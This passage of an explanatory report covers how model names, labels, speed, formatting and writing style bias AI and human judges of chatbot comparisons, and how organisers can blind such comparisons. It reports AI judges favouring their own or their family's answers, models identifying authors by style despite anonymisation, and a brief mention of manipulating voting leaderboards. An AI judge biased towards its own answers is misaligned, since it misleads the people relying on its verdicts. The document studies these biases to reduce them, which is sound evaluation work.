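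The effect on an individual text can be much larger than the average. On the human-written documents, Sonnet scored a text with Claude's name 0.10 points lower on average than the same text with a rival's name. But the difference was −0.56 on a book extract, −0.49 on an article about chess, −0.09 on a teaching assignment and +0.75 on an economics answer. Averaging over many prompts would remove much of this variation, but a verdict on a single answer could change completely. Repeating the request would not remove the effect, because it is specific to that combination of name and text.

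How the judge receives the name may also matter. In a small additional test with the economics answer, Claude's name raised Sonnet's average score by 0.69 points when the prompt included the filename. When Sonnet received the text as an uploaded file in a different software setup, the same name lowered the score by 0.28 points. An organiser measuring the effect of a name should therefore present it exactly as the real comparison would.

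### When people see the names

Most experiments with human judges compare human with AI authorship, and few compare named AI models with each other. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, collected 16,200 judgments from online workers, who chose between human and AI versions of rewritten encyclopaedia introductions, news summaries and persuasive texts. For the introductions, workers preferred the human text 49% of the time without labels, 65% with true labels and 32% when the labels were swapped. The other two tasks gave similar results. The paper's 32.9% figure for the effect of true labels on the introductions is a relative increase, equal to 16 percentage points.

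Swapping the labels in these tasks moved people's choices by 32 to 37 points, about as much as it moved the AI judges in Haverals and Martin's first study. Haverals and Martin's finding that AI judges are more biased than people may therefore be specific to literary style or to the people they recruited. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that, in judgments about faulty arguments, information about the source biased people more than it biased language models.

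*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on real model names. Each of 162 people worked with one of six GPT or Claude models after reading a sometimes false page about it. A person using GPT-3.5, for example, might read that it was GPT-5. Before starting, people who had read about a better model than their own expected their model to be more intelligent (5.46 on a seven-point scale) than people who had read about a worse one (4.79). The gap narrowed over three tasks but did not close, even though the description had no detectable effect on the quality of the finished work.

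This supports the idea that a model's reputation can still affect people's opinion of it after they have used it. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the name, because the page also displayed scores for reasoning, speed and creativity and compared the model with others in its family. Each person used only one model, so the experiment can't show how often the description would have changed a choice between two answers.

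In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 24 students chose between answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to questions about digital circuits. The researchers showed the models' names to imitate how students choose AI tools in practice. The students also picked which models to compare, often because they already knew or liked them. Their verdicts therefore reflect both the quality of the answers and the students' existing preferences.

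Arena's millions of blind votes can't show how seeing a model's name changes the verdict because, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out, the voters can't judge a model by its reputation. Comparing these votes with those of visitors who chose two models by name wouldn't isolate the effect either, since the two groups may differ in their prompts and preferences.

An organiser could test the effect of names directly by showing people the same pairs of answers and deciding at random whether each person sees no names, the true names or swapped names. The organiser would need nearly 800 independent verdicts without names, and as many with the true names, to have an 80% chance of detecting the seven-point shift in the example at the start of this section.

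## How to hide model identities, and what still shows through

To stop model names from affecting the verdict, the organiser has to find every place where a judge could see one. Names can appear in the heading above an answer, in filenames, in web links and in the answers themselves. Popov found that a filename alone can change a score.

### Preparing a blind comparison

The safest method is to build each request to the judge from scratch, using a program that copies only the prompt and the text of both answers into a new record. Deleting names from the original record is riskier, because the organiser may forget a field that identifies the model indirectly, such as its price per token.

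The judge still needs labels for the answers. Labels such as "Answer 1" and "Answer 2" should refer to positions, and the program should assign the models to positions again for each prompt. If one model were "Model K" throughout, a person who had judged 30 prompts might have learned that Model K usually writes good code, and the label would work like a real name. An AI judge can't learn this if it receives each pair in a separate request, but it can if one request contains many pairs.

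The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* lets developers test unreleased models, each under its own anonymous label. Regular visitors could come to recognise these labels, which would then serve as names. Arena reveals them only after a vote, so a familiar label shouldn't influence that vote, but it could in a comparison that displayed the label beside the answer.

The program must also save a key, a file that records which model wrote each answer and which slot it occupied. Neither the judges nor the people who clean the data should be able to open the key until all the verdicts are in. Those cleaning the data have to decide what to do with broken or incomplete answers, for example, and might be more lenient if they knew a favourite model had written one.

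A chatbot can also name its maker in an answer, most obviously when a user asks who built it. *Chatbot Arena* describes a keyword filter that removes conversations containing model names, such as GPT or Claude, or company names, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Such a filter can change a model's win rate. Suppose model X wins 110 of 200 comparisons, or 55%, and names itself in ten answers, all of them refusals that lose. Removing those ten comparisons raises its win rate to 110 of 190, or 57.9%.

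The organiser can instead replace each name with a neutral placeholder. This keeps the comparison in the sample, but the judge can still see that the answer contained a name, and placeholders make little sense for prompts about AI companies. A reasonable compromise is to leave out questions about the model's own identity when choosing prompts, use placeholders elsewhere and report how many answers needed them.

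Judges should see the models' names only after they vote, and often not even then. Volunteers may enjoy finding out which model they preferred, but each time they see a name, they learn what that model's answers look like. A person who will judge hundreds of pairs shouldn't see any names until the whole comparison is over.

### Speed and formatting as clues

An AI judge receives finished text, but people often watch the answers appear. They can see how fast each model writes and how long it pauses before the first word, and a long pause suggests that the model reasons before it replies.

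Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that users of its leaderboard tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. Scale, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, launched the leaderboard in September 2025. It suggests that users may take a longer wait as a sign of more careful thought, but warns that a factor it didn't measure could explain the pattern. When Scale adjusted the ranking for loading time alone, Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell from second place to seventh.

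Such an adjustment subtracts the average effect of waiting, but users still see the delay and can use it to guess the model. The organiser can remove this clue by holding back both answers until both are complete, but users then always have to wait for the slower model.

Formatting is harder to deal with. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often returned text without Markdown, the markup for headings, lists and bold type, and Scale found that users preferred richer formatting. Adjusting for Markdown alone moved o3 from ninth place to fifth. Missing formatting can also help a regular user recognise a model. An organiser can display every answer as plain text, but clear formatting helps readers, so this may remove something the judge should assess.

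### Arena and SEAL Showdown

A visitor to Arena doesn't choose the two models in an anonymous comparison and has no earlier sample of their writing. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, the same two models answer any follow-up prompts until the visitor votes. A longer conversation gives the visitor more evidence about quality but also more clues to identity. After the visitor votes and the models are revealed, Arena draws new ones, even if the visitor stays in the same chat. Otherwise, the visitor would know which models were answering the next prompt.

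In SEAL Showdown, users chat with a model of their choice, and the site occasionally offers them a comparison, which they can decline before seeing any answers. If they accept, one answer comes from the model they were already using and the other from a model the site chooses. Both answers appear at the same time without model names, and the user picks the left one, the right one, "both good" or "both bad". The site then reveals the names, continues the conversation from the preferred answer and suggests switching to the winner.

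Scale Labs' *SEAL Showdown Methodology* calls this blind evaluation because users don't know which model wrote which answer. But they know that one answer comes from their current model, whose earlier replies are in the same conversation. If one of the new answers matches those replies in tone, layout and speed, the user can make a good guess at which model wrote it. Loyalty to the current model, or a wish to try something else, could then affect the vote.

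Scale's ranking formula includes a term for the current model, meaning the one the user was already talking to. Like an order term, it adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of one answer, here the current model's. This corrects for an advantage that is the same for every model, but not for some models having more loyal users than others. Suppose being the current model adds 0.2 to the log-odds on average, but 0.4 for model X and nothing for model Y. After the correction, X's log-odds are still 0.2 too high whenever it is the current model, which raises its chance of winning an even contest by about five percentage points.

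Scale's report doesn't test how often users recognise their current model, but the site could do so by asking them to guess after they vote and before it reveals the names. If users got 120 of 200 guesses right, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because random guessing would produce a result at least that far from 100 less than 1% of the time. Some users may assume that the better answer came from their current model. They would be right when that model won and wrong when it lost, so the site should check the guesses separately for wins and losses.

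Showdown's users get little practice at recognising models from the reveals. About 60% took part in three or fewer comparisons, and users with fewer than 20 accounted for 95.3% of all comparisons. Most of their ability to recognise a model probably comes from using it.

### Hiding names in only one place

When AI models pass text to one another, their names can leak at several points. *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (Dietrich, 2026) tests what happens when an organiser removes only some of those names. It uses TRUST, a system that scores political statements from −2 to +2 on each of factual argument, respect and emotional appeal. Three AI models, called advocates, score every statement from a critical, a balanced and a charitable viewpoint. If their scores differ enough, each advocate reads the others' scores and reasons, then can revise its own.

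The advocates could see model names in the fact-check they received at the start and in the other advocates' scores in the second round. Dietrich hid the names either in the second round only or in both places, and compared each version with one that showed every name. Dietrich measured how far each advocate's score moved in the direction of the other two advocates' average. If the others averaged −0.5, for example, a change from 0 to −1 counted as +1, and a change from 0 to +1 counted as −1.

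The table shows how much further the advocates moved towards the others when all the names were visible than when Dietrich hid them.

| Models used as advocates | Hidden in the second round only | Hidden in both places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.009 | +0.030 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.018 | +0.037 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.003 | +0.087 |
| One of each | +0.003 | −0.031 |

Hiding names in the second round made almost no difference. Dietrich concludes that the names in the two places had opposite effects that cancelled out when both were visible, so an evaluator who hid only one set would wrongly find no bias.

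The data are too noisy to establish this. None of the effects was statistically significant, as Dietrich acknowledges. The study ran twice, under the same conditions, the version with every name visible, once for each column of the table. With Gemini advocates, the average movement was 0.407 in one run and 0.469 in the other. That difference of 0.062 is larger than every effect in the table except GPT's +0.087.

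Hiding names everywhere still makes sense, because it takes almost no effort and a test of partial blinding can't show the effect of full blinding. But with every name hidden, GPT advocates still moved towards the others by 0.566 on average, compared with 0.653 with names visible. Dietrich attributes most of this movement to the other advocates' arguments.

### Anonymous answers in a debate

Labels had a much larger effect in multi-agent debate, where several AI models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2026) found that models often gave another model's answer more weight than their own because of how the prompt labelled it.

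The usual prompt shows a model its earlier answer as its own "most recent opinion" and lists the opinions of "other agents". The anonymised prompt presents both answers as opinions from agents, numbered 1 and 2 in random order. When the two answers differ, the model can adopt the other answer, keep its own or give a new one. Choi and colleagues call the share of these cases in which it adopts the other answer "conformity" and the share in which it keeps its own "obstinacy".

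They describe the choice with a simple formula. Before reading the two answers again, the model has some belief in the other answer, b₁, and in its own, b₂. Reading them adds a weight w₁ to the other answer and w₂ to its own. The chance of choosing an answer is its share of the total belief T after this update, so

conformity − obstinacy = [(b₁ − b₂) + (w₁ − w₂)] / T

The first difference reflects the model's prior beliefs, and the second reflects whose answer it was. Without labels, the model has no basis for weighting the answers differently, so w₁ and w₂ should be equal. The effect of identity is therefore the gap between conformity and obstinacy with labels, minus the same gap without them.

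The table shows this gap, in percentage points, for 272 questions from a professional medicine test. A positive figure means the model adopted the other answer more often than it kept its own.

| Model | Usual prompt | Anonymised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | +60.8 | +2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +43.5 | +2.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +23.6 | +3.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +15.1 | −15.7 |
| Mistral-7B | −8.2 | −6.7 |

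With the usual labelled prompt, Qwen2.5-32B adopted the other answer 80.0% of the time and kept its own 19.2% of the time. Without labels, the figures were 51.2% and 48.8%. Across all five models and four tests, the labels pushed the model towards the other answer in 18 of 20 cases.

Anonymisation hardly changed accuracy. On the medical questions, Qwen2.5-32B switched from a correct answer to a wrong one 64.3% less often, but it also switched from a wrong answer to a correct one 14.9% less often. Choi and colleagues argue that we shouldn't generally expect anonymisation to raise accuracy, since removing a label gives the model no new evidence about the question.

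This experiment can't show whether models recognise their own style, because both answers came from copies of the same model. Once the labels were removed, nothing distinguished a model's own answer from the other. The gap should then be zero on average, so a remaining gap such as Llama's probably comes from chance or a detail of the set-up. In a further test, Choi and colleagues gave the copies different roles, such as doctor or programmer, but the underlying model was still the same. When different companies' models write the answers, style can still be a clue after the labels are removed.

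### What remained in the medical study

In the medical experiment by Ansari and colleagues, the names were hidden but judges could still use style as a clue. Although they were told not to work out who had written what, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher on average than other judges did. Showing the names on 200 of the questions reduced this self-preference slightly, by 0.094 places (95% interval 0.040 to 0.148), or about 8%.

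The reduction also varied between judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro's self-preference fell from 0.78 places to 0.54 when it saw the names, while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell only from 2.98 to 2.90. After a correction for testing eight judges, only Claude Opus 5's drop of 0.11 was statistically clear.

The scoring criteria don't seem to cause the self-preference, which averaged 1.26 places when the judges ranked answers to 100 questions without any criteria. It was about half as large, 0.53 to 0.62 places, when they ranked simulated consultations with patients.

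These results are compatible with the experiments in which labels clearly changed scores, such as the 0.43-point gain that Chae and colleagues found for "your own selection", because the medical study's measure leaves out any effect that a name has on all judges equally. Suppose a judge ranks its own answer third and the other judges rank it 4.2 on average, a difference of 1.2 places. If showing a famous name moves that answer up one place for every judge, the ranks become 2 and 3.2, and the difference is still 1.2. Names could therefore have changed the rankings considerably without changing measured self-preference. Saraf and colleagues counted how often judges chose each post, which does capture such a change.

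The labels also differed. Chae and colleagues told a judge that a selection was its own, sometimes falsely, while the medical judges saw only true model names and had to identify their own.

Labels could also affect verdicts more when the alternatives were close in quality, as they were in Chae and colleagues' matched pairs. The medical answers varied much more, and Claude Opus 5 already ranked its own answer above nearly all the others without names, so its name could hardly raise it further. It can therefore be true both that names change verdicts and that a judge favours its own answers when names are hidden.

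### Recognition by style

AI models have habits of wording that a computer can detect. In *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on short sequences of letters, words and parts of speech. The classifiers could tell apart texts by ChatGPT, Claude and people with high accuracy. Models from the same family often had similar fingerprints, even when they differed greatly in size.

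In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, Dietrich (2026) tested whether language models can identify which model wrote a short political analysis. The analyses were written for TRUST, and model names were removed from the prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large each analysed the same statements five times. Dietrich then trained a small language model to identify the author, with a fifth category for texts by other models. Two larger models were given the same task with only the four known authors as options, and with either no examples or 40.

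The F1 score in the table combines the share of a model's texts that the classifier identifies with how often it is right when it names that model. A perfect score is 1.

| Classifier | Possible authors | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained for the task, on new statements | 5 | 0.978 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 40 examples | 4 | 0.996 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no examples | 4 | 0.705 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, 40 examples | 4 | 0.387 |
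| Llama-3.3-70B, no examples | 4 | about 0.2 |

The small model needed only about 440 training texts to do almost as well. Llama without examples did no better than guessing, so the ability to recognise authors varies greatly between models. Claude improved from 0.705 to 0.996 with a few examples, which is another reason not to reveal names while a comparison is still running.

Without examples, Claude identified 79.1% of its own texts, 62.2% of GPT's, 43.6% of Mistral's and 96.9% of Gemini's. Dietrich sees a possible sign of self-recognition in these results, but a general ability to tell styles apart explains them at least as well, since Claude identified Gemini's texts more often than its own.

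These texts were probably easier to identify than ordinary chatbot answers, because they all had the same narrow purpose and the models wrote them at a low temperature, which makes wording more uniform. Some habits were also very obvious, such as GPT-5.2's frequent use of the phrase "not verifiable as stated". The study measured only recognition, so it doesn't show that the classifiers would have favoured any author. A judge might also favour a familiar style without being able to name the model behind it.

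People can also deliberately break anonymity on public voting sites. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* warns that rankings are vulnerable if a site lacks adequate defences.

### Judges from other families

The simplest way to avoid self-preference is to use a judge that isn't one of the models being compared. Choosing another model from the same developer may not be enough. Ansari and colleagues found that the two judges from a family ranked that family's answers 1.27 places higher on average than judges from other families did. They note that this figure includes each model's judgment of its own answer, so it can't by itself show whether judges also favour the other model in their family.

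Combining their two averages gives a rough estimate. Suppose a judge ranks its own answer x places higher than judges from other families do, and the other judge in its family ranks that answer y places higher than they do. The family result is the average of the two, so (x + y) / 2 = 1.27. The result for a model's own answers compares its ranking with the average from all seven other judges, one of which belongs to the family, so x − y/7 = 1.22. Solving these equations gives x as about 1.4 and y as about 1.2. On average, a judge seems to favour answers from the other model in its family almost as much as its own, although this may partly reflect a shared view of what makes a good medical answer.

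The choice of judge matters because OpenAI's models are the most common judges in medical AI evaluation, according to a review that Ansari and colleagues cite. The two OpenAI models in their study, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, had the largest self-preference, at 2.94 and 2.22 places.

If the contestants come from three or more families, the organiser can have each pair judged by a model from a family that wrote neither answer. Different pairs then have different judges, so the ranking model has to account for differences in the judges' sensitivity and position bias. If the contestants and available judges all come from the same two families, using one judge from each family is better than using a single judge. But the judges' biases cancel out only if they are equally strong, and in the medical study the strength of these biases varied widely.

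### Mixed panels

Ansari and colleagues recommend panels that include several model families, but they didn't test whether such panels agree better with physicians. A panel reduces self-preference but doesn't remove it. When the results of eight judges are averaged, each model still gets one-eighth of the advantage that its own judge gives it, or about 0.37 places for Sol and 0.08 for Claude Sonnet 5.

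Averaged over all eight judges, Sol's rank is 4.30 and Sonnet's is 4.39. Excluding each model's ranking of its own answer changes these to about 4.67 and 4.47, which puts Sonnet ahead. Organisers can therefore improve a panel at no extra cost by leaving out each judge's verdicts on its own family's answers.

A panel can't correct a preference that all its members share. For example, if the medical judges' preference for longer answers is partly a bias, adding more AI judges with the same bias would make the result look more certain but not make it more accurate.

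### Rewriting the answers

Among these remedies, only rewriting every answer in one style changes the clues in the text. Dietrich proposes it to make anonymisation complete, but doesn't test it.

Evidence from a related task suggests that rewriting only partly hides style. McGovern and colleagues tested whether a paraphrasing program could disguise AI text as human writing. Their simple classifier's F1 score fell from 0.992 to 0.761, while a version that used a language model's representation of the text fell from 0.992 to 0.848. Both could still detect much of the AI text, and paraphrasing also changed the text's readability. The loss of accuracy could be larger or smaller when the task is to identify which AI model wrote a text.

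The model that rewrites the answers shouldn't come from the same family as any model being compared, because its own style will be in every answer. The organiser should also check a sample of the rewrites for lost facts, added claims and corrected mistakes, since correcting mistakes helps the weaker model most.

Another option is to judge both the original and the rewritten answers. If the winner stays the same, style probably didn't decide the result. If it changes, either the judge was responding to style or the rewriting altered the content, and people need to read some of the pairs to find out which. This works best when facts or reasoning matter most. When the task is to write a letter or a story, the wording is part of what the judge should assess, and rewriting would change it.
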